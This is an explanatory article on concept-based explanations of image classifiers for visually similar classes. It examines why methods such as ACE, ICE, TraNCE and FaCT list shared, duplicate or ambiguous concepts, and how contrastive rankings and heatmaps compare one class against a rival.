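# Shared, duplicate and ambiguous concepts in explanations of image classifiers with similar classes

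## Concepts, similar classes and the three failures

A concept explanation describes why an image classifier assigned an image to a class, in terms of visual features that a person can recognise. Older explanation methods colour the pixels that mattered most, which shows where the evidence is but not what it is. A concept explanation lists features such as "beak", "striped texture" or "car wheel", usually with a few example images for each and a number for how much it counted. Here, a *concept* is a visual feature (a part, texture, colour or object) that the explanation presents as one unit of the classifier's reasoning. A *prototype* is a training image, or a region of one, that serves as an example of the concept.

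Researchers use such lists to check what a classifier relies on. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) applied their method, ACE, to a widely used classifier and found that the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. They then inspected 50 training images of the class, and 48 showed a jersey.

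Such lists become harder to read when the classes look alike. *TraNCE* (Akpudo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that extracts concepts from a trained classifier with a variational autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress data and rebuild it. Akpudo and colleagues applied it to InceptionV3, a standard classifier, with 32 concepts, and looked at the classes eagle and macaw. One concept was "feathers", and its prototypes came from the image folders of both classes. Akpudo and colleagues asked whose feathers had been discovered. Feathers are a fair reason to think a photograph shows a bird, but alone they don't explain why it was classified as an eagle rather than a macaw.

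For the same two classes, some prototypes also duplicated others, and some were ambiguous, meaning that a person could not tell what they represented. Akpudo and colleagues call both problems rare, although a count elsewhere in their paper suggests many more cases. They suggest improving the classifier, since it may separate similar classes poorly and a better one would then lead to better explanations. They also suggest that the explainer could prioritize concepts that contrast. Their illustration shows that these problems occur, but it covers only one pair of classes in one network, which is too little evidence to decide between the two suggestions.

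A *shared concept* is one that explanations list as important for two or more classes, as "feathers" was in this case (some authors call it "cross-class"). *Duplicate concepts* are two or more entries in the same list that a person takes to be the same feature. An *ambiguous concept* is a single entry whose prototypes or name can be read in several ways. For example, a patch of brown plumage against a branch might stand for the colour, the texture, the wing or the perch. Whether concepts are duplicate or ambiguous depends on the person looking at them. Ghorbani and colleagues found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces listed as separate concepts, and left open whether the network represents them differently.

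Their paper also sets out three properties that a concept should have. Meaningfulness requires that different people attach similar meanings to the concept, which they don't do for an ambiguous concept. Coherency requires that a concept's examples resemble one another and differ from the examples of other concepts, but the examples of duplicate concepts don't differ enough. Importance requires that the concept be necessary for the correct prediction of its class. A shared concept such as "feathers" can have all three properties for both eagles and macaws, because ACE applies these requirements to one class at a time.

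A shared concept can be a failure even when the explanation is accurate. If feathers in an image raise the classifier's output for both eagle and macaw, an explanation that lists feathers under both classes describes the classifier correctly, but the reader still doesn't know which feature led the classifier to predict one class rather than the other.

### Fine-grained classification

*Fine-grained classification* is the task of telling apart classes that look much alike. In *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning*, Wei, Song and colleagues (2021) define these classes as subordinate categories of one broader category, such as species of bird, models of car or breeds of dog. Their opening example is the Siberian Husky and the Alaskan Malamute. The task is difficult because the classes differ little from each other, while images within a class differ a great deal in pose, scale and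 rotation. In generic recognition, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bird, a fruit or a dog, the differences between classes are larger than those within a class.

By this definition, eagle and macaw are a fine-grained pair because both are birds, though hardly anyone would confuse them. A shared body plan was therefore enough for "feathers" to appear under two classes, even without the classes looking nearly identical.

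General-purpose image classifiers can also have many fine-grained classes. TraNCE and ACE both explain classifiers trained on the data of the ImageNet challenge, an annual competition with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds in 2012 to test finer distinctions. Since then, 120 of the classes, or about one in eight, have been dog breeds, whereas PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark, has one class for all dogs.

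CUB-200-2011 is the usual test bed for birds. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes 11,788 photographs of 200 species, annotated with 15 body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes. Most of the attributes record the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part, and belly colour alone has 15 options. Some species look very different, such as pelicans and sparrows, but others, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to expert bird watchers. All the species share the same basic parts and differ mostly in how those parts look, so a concept that a reader would call "belly" fits all 200 classes.

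Caltech warns on the dataset's page that these photographs overlap with ImageNet. If a bird classifier starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, some of its test images may have been in the pretraining data, and its accuracy may look better than it is.

### Activations, logits and concept vectors

The classifiers are convolutional neural networks, stacks of layers that each turn one grid of numbers into another. The numbers at an inner layer are the *activations*. In ResNet50, another common classifier, the last convolutional layer outputs a 7 by 7 grid for a photograph of standard size, with 2,048 numbers at each position. Each position corresponds roughly to a region of the photograph, and its 2,048 numbers describe that region. The final layer converts these descriptions into one raw output per class, the *logit*. A last step rescales the logits into probabilities.

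The 2,048 numbers define a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. A *concept vector* is a direction in that space that represents one concept. For example, a direction can represent "hooked beak" if regions with hooked beaks lie further along it than other regions do. The *concept score* of a region or image is how strongly the concept is present in it, measured here by how far its activations extend along the vector. The *concept weight* is how much a class's logit rises per unit of concept score. The concept's *contribution* is its score times its weight, which is the part of the logit that the explanation attributes to the concept.

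A direction does not necessarily match a word. When a method finds its own vectors, as TraNCE does, a person looks at the prototypes afterwards and gives the vectors names such as "feathers".

### From the images of one class to a list of concepts

The concepts in an explanation come from one of three kinds of method. Extraction methods search a trained network's activations for concept vectors without changing the network. Prototype networks learn a set of typical image parts during training and classify a new image by its resemblance to them. Chen and colleagues presented an early example in 2019. Methods with concepts named in advance use a list that people write, usually with example images for each entry, and measure how strongly the network's output depends on each concept.

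TraNCE extracts concepts, and the procedure it builds on has changed little in outline since Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE). ACE takes a trained classifier and a set of images of one class; Ghorbani and colleagues used 50. An algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures. Fifty images yield about 7,250 segments. ACE then resizes each segment to the classifier's input size, runs it through the network and records the activations at a late inner layer.

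ACE treats segments with similar activations as examples of one concept. It sorts them into 25 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering procedure, and keeps the 40 segments nearest to the centre of each. It discards clusters with very few members and clusters whose segments come from only one or a few images, such as a patch of grass that fills one picture of a police van. The justification is an earlier finding that distance between activations in the late layers of such networks corresponds to how similar two pictures look to people. Ghorbani and colleagues say that the main limitation of their method is how reliable this measure of similarity is.

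In the last step, ACE ranks the remaining clusters by importance using TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 for concepts named in advance. TCAV shifts the activations of each image of the class slightly in the direction of the concept's examples and calculates the share of images for which the output for that class rises. A score of 0.9 means that the output rose for nine images in ten, regardless of how much it rose.

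ACE offers no way back from its clusters to the classifier's output. The segments it discards take information with them, and a segment either belongs to a cluster or does not, with no degrees. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, designed a successor, ICE, to remove this obstacle. ICE dispenses with segments and works on the activations directly, normally those of the last convolutional layer. Take *n* images of one class, each with a grid of *h* by *w* positions and *c* numbers at every position. Stack all the positions into one table *V*, with *n* × *h* × *w* rows and *c* columns. ICE then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to *V*:

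*V* = *SP* + *U*

Each row of *P* is a concept vector of *c* numbers, and the user chooses the number of rows. *S* holds the concept scores, with one row per position and one column per concept. *U* is what is left over. The technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, makes the sum of the squared entries of *U* as small as it can while allowing no negative numbers in *S* or *P*. For example, a class with 1,300 training images, the most in any ImageNet class, would produce 63,700 rows from ResNet50, and using ten concepts would shrink each row from 2,048 numbers to ten.

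The non-negativity constraint suits the activations, which in most recent networks cannot fall below zero. It also means that ICE can only add concepts together to approximate the activations, so it cannot describe something as "beak" minus "wing". For a new image, ICE keeps *P* fixed and solves only for *S*.

In ResNet50 and many similar networks, only two operations lie between these activations and the logit: an average over all positions, written GAP for global average pooling, and a weighted sum. Both are linear, so the factorisation carries straight through. With *W* for the weights that the final layer assigns to one class and *b* for a constant,

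logit = GAP(*S*)*PW* + GAP(*U*)*W* + *b*

The product *PW* is the list of concept weights, one per concept and the same for every image. In an invented example, a photograph of an eagle has average concept scores of 0.8 for "hooked beak" and 0.5 for "feathers". Their weights for the class eagle are 10 and 6, so they contribute 8 and 3 to the logit. If the leftover term adds 1 and the constant 0.2, the logit is 12.2, and the two concepts account for 11 of it. Because *W* is specific to a class, multiplying the same concept vectors by the macaw's *W* gives "feathers" a different weight.

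At earlier layers, the logit is no longer a linear function of the activations, so ICE has to estimate the concept weights. It moves the activations slightly forwards and backwards along a concept vector, measures the change in the logit, and averages over positions and images. Zhang and colleagues prefer the last layer mainly because it avoids this estimation and because later layers represent parts and objects, while earlier ones represent edges and textures.

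ICE shows the reader each concept as a few pictures. It picks the training images with the highest average score for the concept, rescales the scores within each image to run from 0 to 1, and highlights the regions above 0.5. The reader doesn't see the concept's vector of 2,048 numbers and has to infer the feature from the highlighted regions.

Later methods extract concepts differently. TraNCE replaces the factorisation with its autoencoder. *Zero Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision Critical Features* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a few of many learned directions, to obtain clearer concepts. ACE and ICE treat each class separately. Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate factorisation for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and each of the 200 bird species. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) lists class-specific concepts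 among the restrictive assumptions of methods that explain a network after training. Running ICE on eagles and then on macaws produces two tables of concept vectors, and no step in the procedure compares them.

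## Why similar classes receive the same concept

Similar classes receive the same concept partly because the classifier computes all its logits from the same activations, and partly because most extraction methods examine one class at a time. The shared activations alone can make "feathers" the top concept for both eagle and macaw, even when the explanation contains no mistake.

### A concept that dominates two logits and separates neither

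In a network with average pooling and a linear last layer, the formula behind ICE splits each logit into one contribution per concept. Write *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on for a photograph's average concept scores, *e*₁, *e*₂ for the eagle's concept weights and *m*₁, *m*₂ for the macaw's. Then

eagle logit = *s*₁*e*₁ + *s*₂*e*₂ + … + remainder + constant

macaw logit = *s*₁*m*₁ + *s*₂*m*₂ + … + remainder + constant

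The remainder is what the leftover activations add. Like the constant, it has its own value for each class. The scores are the same in both lines, because they describe the photograph and not the class. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the gap that decides between the two birds:

gap = *s*₁(*e*₁ − *m*₁) + *s*₂(*e*₂ − *m*₂) + … + difference in remainders + difference in constants

So a concept's contribution to the eagle logit depends on its weight for eagle, while its part in the gap depends on how far its two weights differ. Here is an invented eagle photograph, with the remainders and constants set to zero:

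| Concept | Score | Eagle weight | Contribution to eagle | Macaw weight | Contribution to macaw | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| feathers | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| hooked beak | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| white head | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| **Logit** | | | **7.8** | | **6.2** | **1.6** |

Feathers contribute 77% of the eagle logit and 97% of the macaw logit, but none of the 1.6 gap between the two logits. A list sorted by contribution would put feathers first for both classes. For eagle, it would put the white head last, although the white head accounts for well over half of the gap.

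The probabilities depend on the gap between the logits. If eagle and macaw were the only two classes, logits of 7.8 and 6.2 would give eagle a probability of 83%. Doubling the score for feathers raises the logits to 13.8 and 12.2, and removing feathers lowers them to 1.8 and 0.2. Eagle's probability stays at 83% in both cases.

Feathers still help to distinguish the eagle from classes that aren't birds, which make up most of the classes in ImageNet. Suppose the class fire engine has a weight of zero for all three concepts, and so a logit of zero. The eagle's logit is then 7.8 higher, and feathers account for 6 of that. A concept's importance therefore depends on which classes one compares, and a list made for a single class doesn't specify the comparison.

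In a trained network the two weights will rarely be exactly equal, and a small difference can matter when the concept's score is high. If the macaw's weight for feathers were 2.2 instead of 2, feathers would add 6.6 to the macaw logit and the gap would shrink to 1.0. Feathers would then be first on the eagle's list even though they would favour the macaw by 0.6. Methods that explain a class against another named class, such as the one in *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026), divide the gap between the two logits among the concepts, rather than dividing one class's logit.

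All this assumes one set of concept vectors for both classes, but ACE and ICE extract a separate set for each class. The "feathers" in the eagle's set and the "feathers" in the macaw's set are then different directions, and the same photograph has a different score on each, so their contributions can't be subtracted concept by concept. Applying the macaw's last-layer weights to the eagle's vectors only partly solves this, because features that are common in macaw photographs and rare in eagle photographs have no vector in the eagle's set. Their effect on the macaw logit ends up mostly in the remainder. The size of that effect is unknown for ICE, because Zhang and colleagues compared the size of rebuilt and original logits only for each image's true class.

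### What extraction from a single class finds

Zhang and colleagues say that the directions ICE finds are important and appear frequently. Frequency matters because a concept vector reduces the factorisation's squared error in proportion to the activation it accounts for across all the images of the class. Suppose plumage fills 25 of the 49 positions in a typical eagle photograph and the white head fills 2. If the activations are equally strong everywhere, a vector for plumage accounts for about twelve times as much activation as a vector for the head. When the user allows only a few concepts, plumage will almost certainly get one, but the head may not.

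The same reasoning applies to the macaw photographs, so the factorisation returns plumage there too. It does not favour vectors that are absent from the rival class, because the table contains none of that class's images. Separate extraction therefore returns the features that two classes share, and may miss a small mark that distinguishes them.

ICE uses the last layer's weights only afterwards, when it ranks the concepts. Those weights carry information about rival classes because training set them to separate the classes. But the eagle's weights alone can't show whether feathers help the macaw just as much.

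ACE ranks concepts by comparing each one with neutral images. TCAV obtains a concept vector by finding the boundary between the concept's examples and a set of other images. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) ran this step 20 times per concept, each time with new random counterexamples, and averaged the scores. It filtered out concepts whose score was too close to 0.5, the value at which the class's output falls as often as it rises. Patches of eagle feathers would pass this filter because they differ clearly from random patches and probably raise the eagle's output, and patches of macaw feathers would pass for the same reasons.

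TraNCE has the same restriction to one class. Akpudo and colleagues ran each classifier on images of a single class and trained a separate autoencoder on the resulting activations. Their "feathers" concept still has prototypes from both the eagle and the macaw folders, which is possible because any image can be scored along a concept vector, whichever class the autoencoder was trained on. Akpudo and colleagues chose prototypes from the training set with MMD-critic, an algorithm that selects a few examples whose statistics resemble those of a larger collection. Once macaw photographs are among the candidates, those with strong activations along the feather direction are eligible.

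Mixed prototypes therefore suggest that the network represents the plumage of both birds in much the same way at that layer. Drawing prototypes from the eagle folder alone would make the row of pictures tidier, but it would leave the concept vector unchanged and hide the fact that macaws also match it.

### Concepts that count towards other classes

The overlap also appears when researchers take a photograph of one class and check which concepts of *other* classes it contains. Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues (2020) did this in *MACE* with VGG16, an older convolutional network that they had fine-tuned on ten animal classes. MACE (Model Agnostic Concept Extractor) attaches small trainable modules to a finished classifier, and these modules learn ten concepts for every class. Each concept has a map of where it occurs in the image and a code of 32 numbers that should stay the same wherever it occurs.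 Another module gives each concept a "relevance", which works like a contribution. MACE adds up the relevances of a class's concepts and converts the sum into a probability, which training brings close to the classifier's own probability for the class.

During training, a penalty pushes apart the codes of different concepts only if they belong to the same class. It separates the code for a fox's ears from the code for its legs, but not from the code for a wolf's ears.

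Kumar and colleagues found that concepts from the German shepherd and wolf classes had positive relevance for a photograph of a fox, where they picked out parts such as the ears and legs. In a photograph of a zebra, the tiger's stripe concept responded to the zebra's stripes, and another tiger concept responded to the background. More oddly, a German shepherd concept for ears and eyes had positive relevance for a horse, because it responded to bulges at the horse's front and back that were coloured in a way that made them resemble ears.

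Concepts usually supported wrong classes less strongly. Each of the ten had a clearly lower average relevance when it belonged to a class other than the image's own. When the classifier ranked fox second for a photograph of a wolf, legs were the only fox concept with positive relevance.

These published examples understate how much the classes have in common, because Kumar and colleagues had already deleted the most widely shared concepts as not meaningful. They dropped a concept if more than five of the ten images with the highest relevance for it came from other classes, or if it had positive relevance for more than half of the test images. A concept that two classes share evenly would have about five of its top ten images from the other class, so it might be kept. One that three classes share evenly would have six or seven from the other classes and would be dropped.

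Huang and colleagues instead tried to make the overlap visible. Their system, ConceptExplainer, runs ACE on GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier. It extracted 1,211 concepts from 143 randomly chosen classes, up to ten per class, and clustered them all. They clustered the concepts so that a user could see when two are similar, such as a "snow background" that ACE might find for husky and a "snowy background" it might find for wolf.

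Clustering treats two concepts as the same if they fall in the same cluster and as unrelated otherwise. The system suggests the number of clusters that gives the best-separated groups, but the user can change it. With a single cluster, every concept would be shared, and with 1,211 clusters, none would be. The number of shared concepts therefore depends partly on this setting and can't by itself serve as a measurement of the network.

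Some of the links are nevertheless plausible. The system connected white fur in white wolves with white fur in Samoyeds, a breed of white dog, and connected the windows of several kinds of vehicle. It also linked the stripes of zebras and lionfish, so classes can share a concept without looking alike overall. An urban background was influential for several vehicles but not for jeeps, which many of the photographs show in desert or woodland. Shared backgrounds like this one and the snow come from where people took the pictures.

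Huang and colleagues consider overlap useful because it can help explain why a classifier confuses two classes. But when they interviewed three deep-learning specialists about the system, one asked for a view that highlights how the classes differ.

### The case for shared concepts

Similar classes can receive the same concept because the classifier reuses features across classes. In ResNet50, all 1,000 ImageNet classes draw on the same 2,048 averaged activations. If no two classes could use the same activation, each class would have about two, hardly enough to recognise a bird in every pose and light. Training also favours reuse, because a feature that responds to plumage helps with every bird class and the network gains nothing by learning it again for each species. An explanation that gave every class its own concepts would misdescribe such a network. The classifier's design therefore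 gives little support to complaints about shared concepts, which assume that a good explanation of "eagle" should differ from a good explanation of "macaw".

*Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) gives a small example of this reuse. It compares two collages of several objects, one including a truck and the other a car. Removing the truck lowered the network's similarity score for the two collages, even though the second had no truck, because trucks and cars share features such as wheels, windows and chassis. The paper suggests that using more concepts would yield finer features instead of broad, overlapping classes. This would separate "truck" from "car", but the two classes would still share concepts such as "wheel".

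Parchami-Araghi and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. In October 2025 they presented FaCT, which looks for shared concepts on purpose. They start from a trained B-cos network. In this type of network, the output for any given image equals a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that change from image to image and no constants. They insert a sparse autoencoder that has learned 8,192 or 16,384 concepts from images of all the classes together, and they pass only the rebuilt activations on to the later layers. The leftover activations never reach the output, so the formula loses both its remainder and its constant:

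logit = sum of the concept contributions

Because FaCT uses the same concepts for every class, a user can compare each concept's contributions to any two logits. These contributions are exact because FaCT changes the network so that whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct no longer affects any prediction. The explanations therefore describe the modified classifier. On ImageNet, the change reduced accuracy by less than 3%.

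FaCT was free to share concepts among classes but did not share all of them. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used entropy to measure how each concept's activation was spread over the classes. Entropy is 0 if a concept is active for a single class and about 6.9 if it is equally active for all 1,000. They found concepts across this range. "Fox head" belonged to two classes, so its entropy would be about 0.7 if they shared it evenly, while "animal eyes" occurred in many species. Other concepts were as specific as the beak of a junco, a small songbird. A method evidently does not need to extract concepts separately for each class to find specific ones.

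The main example in FaCT is a photograph of basketball that the classifier took for volleyball. Concepts for the ball, the jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and bare limbs all contributed to both logits. One further concept contributed only to volleyball and another only to basketball. The images that most strongly activated the jersey concept included both volleyball and basketball. In ACE's explanation of a different network, jerseys were the most important concept for basketball. If jerseys contribute to both classes there too, their importance for basketball would be a poor guide to why that network chose basketball over volleyball.

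For comparison, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues explained the same photograph with CRAFT, which, like ICE, extracts concepts separately for each class by non-negative factorisation. CRAFT listed what looks like the floor once for the basketball class and again for the volleyball class, with no indication that the two entries might be one feature.

FaCT displays each contribution as a percentage of all the positive contributions to that class's logit, so the percentages for two classes refer to different totals. In the eagle example, feathers would have 77% for eagle and about 94% for macaw, because the macaw total excludes its negative entry. A reader might conclude that feathers favour the macaw, although they add 6 to both logits. Subtracting the contributions themselves, which FaCT also computes, would give the right answer.

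### Do shared concepts have a clear meaning?

A concept that covers many classes could be a vague mixture of features. To test for this, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues devised a consistency measure, the C²-score, which uses DINOv2, a vision network that learned from images without labels. For each image in which a concept is active, they average DINOv2's description of the picture, giving most weight to the regions that activate the concept. They then compare these averages across images:

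consistency = sum over all pairs of different images *I* and *J* of *a*(*I*) × *a*(*J*) × similarity(*I*, *J*)

Here *a*(*I*) is the concept's activation on image *I*, scaled so that its activations sum to 1. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two averages, and it is high when the regions that activate the concept most strongly have similar DINOv2 embeddings.

The last step subtracts the consistency of a random concept, which highlights arbitrary regions. A random concept has a consistency of 0.0005 over images of all ImageNet classes but averages 0.40 within one class, because photographs of one class resemble each other so much that even meaningless regions look consistent. This raises the raw scores of any method that extracts concepts class by class. For example, subtraction would reduce a concept's raw consistency of 0.7 within its class to about 0.3, while a shared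 concept with a raw consistency of 0.5 over all classes would stay at nearly 0.5.

FaCT's concepts had an average C²-score of 0.37 in one ImageNet network, compared with 0.09 for the network's individual channels. Shared concepts such as "helmet" and "muzzle" were among those with high scores. The score also agrees fairly well with human judgement. When 38 people rated how interpretable a sample of concepts was, each person's ratings correlated positively with the ranking by C²-score, and the correlation was above 0.4 for 33 of them.

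Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also applied FaCT to bird species, a harder test, using a B-cos version of ResNet-34 (a smaller relative of ResNet50) trained on CUB. Consistency rose from 0.24 to 0.37 at the third of the network's four blocks and from 0.32 to 0.58 at the last, while accuracy fell by less than 1%. Example concepts from the third block include heads, beaks, tails and legs on a branch, and many of them are common to several species. The second block has simpler features, such as curves and yellow plumage, and more backgrounds.

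Shared concepts can thus be clear and compatible with good accuracy, even for similar classes. But the CUB results don't show that a reader can use such concepts to tell species apart. A concept that picks out the legs of every perching bird would have an excellent C²-score, because the score is high when a concept is the same thing everywhere, whether or not it separates one class from another.

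### When sharing is an error

If the network represents eagle and macaw plumage in the same way and gives it similar weights for both classes, an explanation that lists the same concept for both is correct. A reader would be mistaken only in taking "important for eagle" to mean "the reason for eagle rather than macaw".

In an extreme case reported in FaCT, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a few concepts at the earlier layers that were active in every image. Deleting them made accuracy drop sharply, so an explanation without them would leave out something the network needs. But because they appear in every explanation, a reader learns nothing about any particular class from seeing them.

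Sharing is an error in the explanation when the network distinguishes two features but the method merges them. For example, a network might have one direction for brown feathers, with a weight of 3 for eagle and 1 for macaw, and another for brightly coloured feathers, with a weight of 1 for eagle and 3 for macaw. If an eagle photograph scores 3 on the brown direction and 0 on the other, this adds 9 to the eagle logit and 3 to the macaw logit. A method with too few concepts might replace the two directions with their average and call it "feathers". If the two directions are at right angles and equally long, the photograph scores 3 on the merged concept, which has a weight of 2 for both classes.

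Those are the numbers in the first row of the table above, so the explanation would again show feathers adding 6 to each logit and nothing to the gap, even though the plumage favours eagle by 6. The remainder contains the missing evidence and is now +3 for eagle and −3 for macaw. Comparing the remainders would therefore reveal which of the two situations holds, while looking at the list of concepts or their prototypes would not.

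Clustering concepts after extraction can merge features in the same way if the clusters are too broad. When each class has its own concept set, a person can also merge features by labeling both the eagle's vector and the macaw's vector "feathers".

Matches like that of a horse's bulges to a dog's ears are a different kind of error, because the feature isn't there at all. MACE learns its own concept maps on top of the classifier, so it is unclear whether the classifier or MACE produced the error. With snow, the explanation may be accurate and the defect may be the classifier's reliance on the background. In that case, a rule that deletes widely shared concepts would remove evidence of the defect.

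Akpudo and colleagues list shared concepts among the limitations of TraNCE, but their question of whether it had found the eagle's feathers or the macaw's may be simple to answer. The answer requires a single feather vector, its weight for each class, and the remainder for each class. If both the weights and the remainders are close, the feathers belong to both birds, and the network must have distinguished them by something else.

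## Explaining one class against a similar one

To show what separated the two birds, an explanation can rank concepts by their contribution to the difference between the two logits rather than to one logit. This contribution is the concept's score times the difference between its weights (predicted class minus rival). Such a ranking is a *contrastive explanation*, which shows why the classifier chose one class rather than another specific class. In the eagle example, the white head ranks first (1.0), then the hooked beak (0.6) and feathers (0), the reverse of their order by contribution to one logit. A negative value means the concept favours the rival. The classifier needs no retraining, because its last layer already holds the weights for every class.

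The order depends on the rival. Suppose the classifier also has a class vulture, with weights of 2 for feathers, 1 for the hooked beak and −0.5 for the white head. The vulture's logit for the same photograph is 6.8, only 1.0 below the eagle's. The white head supplies all of that gap, and the beak drops out because it counts as much for vulture as for eagle. Against the fire engine, whose weights are all zero, feathers return to the top:

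| Concept | Gap to macaw | Gap to vulture | Gap to fire engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| feathers | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| hooked beak | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| white head | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **1.6** | **1.0** | **7.8** |

All three columns correctly describe how one classifier treated one photograph, but each is the answer to a different question. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviews research on how people explain events. He concludes that when people ask why something happened, they are comparing it with something that did not happen, and that people choose causes based on the difference between the two.

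### Ranking concepts in a trained network

In July 2026, Visser, Roberts and Hammer applied the idea to a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Their method, *Contrastive Concept Importance*, uses non-negative factorisation, as ICE does, to extract ten concepts from images of the predicted class. It then divides the gap among them with Integrated Gradients, which raises all the concept scores together from zero to their actual values and adds up each concept's effect on the gap along the way. If only linear operations follow the concepts, that effect is constant, and each concept's share of the gap is exactly its score times the difference in weights.

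The main example is the beagle against the English foxhound, two hounds that the network often confuses. One beagle concept was important in the ordinary ranking for beagle but mattered much less for the choice between the breeds. Another beagle concept strongly favoured the foxhound. A reader of the ordinary ranking could have taken both concepts as evidence for beagle.

To test the rankings, Visser and colleagues removed the two top-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes and measured the change in the gap. The gap moved further in the predicted direction than when they removed random concepts. The advantage over the ordinary ranking was clearest for concepts that favour the rival class. They found that the order and signs of the values were reliable, but caution against relying on their exact size because the factorisation rebuilds the activations imperfectly.

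When concepts rebuild a model's activations imperfectly, the error distorts a contrast between two classes more than the explanation of a single class. Suppose the leftover activations add 0.5 to the eagle logit and subtract 0.5 from the macaw logit. They make up 6% of the eagle logit but 38% of the gap between the two logits, because the large contribution from feathers cancels out in the gap. A set of concepts can therefore account for nearly all of a class's logit and still miss much of what distinguishes that class from a similar one.

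Another test by Visser and colleagues suggests that this happens. For 12 classes, they checked whether removing the top two contrastive concepts changed only the model's preference between a class and its rival, or also a broader preference, such as for dogs over everything else. With distant rivals, the effect was fairly specific to the pair. It was less specific for the beagle against the foxhound, and they conclude that the concepts represent much of the "dogness" of both breeds. The ranking was therefore least specific for similar classes, where specificity is most needed. A likely cause is that the ten concepts came from beagle photographs alone, which favours common features over small distinguishing marks. Visser and colleagues propose trying concepts learned from all classes together, as FaCT's are.

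### Comparing the concepts of two photographs

Kaidashova, Finzel and Schmid (2025), in *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification*, contrast classes without subtracting weights. They fine-tuned VGG16 on just two classes, teapots and vases, with about 630 training images of each. Both classes fall under "vessel" in the hierarchy behind ImageNet, so they look somewhat alike.

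The method starts from a photograph that the network classifies correctly, such as one of a teapot. The convolutional layers turn the photograph into a list of numbers. The method then pairs it with the correctly classified photograph from the other class, here vases, whose list is most similar. Similarity is measured by the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

The next step scores the concepts in both photographs, treating each of the 512 units in a chosen convolutional layer as one concept. Concept Relevance Propagation measures each unit's relevance, meaning how much it contributed to the prediction, by tracing the prediction backwards through the network along only the paths that pass through that unit. The method then sorts the units by relevance, separately for each photograph.

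Finally, it deletes the units that occur in both lists and puts the rest into a fixed sentence: the network classified the image as a teapot instead of a vase because the image contains certain concepts and lacks others. A person or a program can optionally name the units.

Kaidashova and colleagues measured how long these explanations were, assuming that people understand short ones more easily. They ranked the units by relevance and divided them into four bands, each supplying 25% of the total relevance. Over 615 teapots and 328 vases, the median explanation had about 17 concepts in the strongest band, then 40, 78 and 100 in the others. Kaidashova and colleagues conclude that highly relevant concepts distinguish the classes better, so fewer are needed. But much of this pattern comes from how they drew the bands. A band takes 25 units to fill if each supplies 1% of the relevance, and 250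 if each supplies 0.1%.

They also tested whether explanation length stayed the same when they altered the photographs. Turning the pictures upside down made a significant difference only in the weakest band. Rotating them by 10 degrees, which seems milder, made a significant difference in the two middle bands. For the strongest band, they call the difference insignificant in one place and significant in another, and their table supports calling it significant. Random noise changed the length in every band, but they report shorter explanations in their results and longer ones in their discussion. Length is a weak test of stability, since all the concepts in an explanation could change while its length stayed the same. Kaidashova and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine which concepts changed.

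Deleting shared concepts is also less precise than subtracting weights. A macaw has a hooked beak too, so the beak could appear in both lists and be deleted from the explanation, even though it accounts for 0.6 of the 1.6 gap in the eagle example. The result also depends on the partner photograph. For example, "handle" may drop out of the contrast if the vase in that photograph has handles, but may stay if it doesn't.

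### Heatmaps that compare classes

Heatmap explanations have the same problem. A class activation map (CAM) weights each channel's activation map by how much the channel raises the class's logit, adds the weighted maps together and usually keeps only the positive part. When Grad-CAM, a common version, is applied just before a linear classifier, these weights are proportional to the classifier's last-layer weights, so two classes with similar last-layer weights get similar heatmaps.

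*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) measured how often heatmaps for different classes highlight the same pixels. It compared the top 5% of pixels in the heatmaps for a network's top two predicted classes. Grad-CAM met the paper's standard, a median overlap significantly below half, in only one of four ImageNet networks. It failed in that network too when the activations came from a different layer.

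Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, change what the heatmap explains. They replace the logit of the predicted class with its difference from the logit of a similar class, so that the weight of each channel becomes

channel weight = weight for the predicted class − *γ* × weight for the similar class

*γ* sets the strength of the comparison and is 0.6 by default. At 0, the method produces an ordinary heatmap, and at 1, it explains the full gap between the two classes' logits. The final map averages comparisons with three similar classes. Finer-CAM needs no photograph of the other class. For a blue grosbeak, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the blue body, which also raises the logit for the grandala, another blue bird. Finer-CAM highlighted the wings, which differ in colour between the two species.

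Zhang, Gu and colleagues judged the maps by masking the highest-scoring 5% of pixels and measuring how much more the classifier's confidence fell for the correct class than for its closest rival. Adding the comparison to Grad-CAM increased this relative drop from 0.174 to 0.192 on a dataset of 525 bird species, from 0.101 to 0.112 on CUB and from 0.055 to 0.060 on car models. The gains were small, though consistent across three kinds of heatmap. The classifiers were linear layers on top of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and their accuracy on CUB was only 58%.

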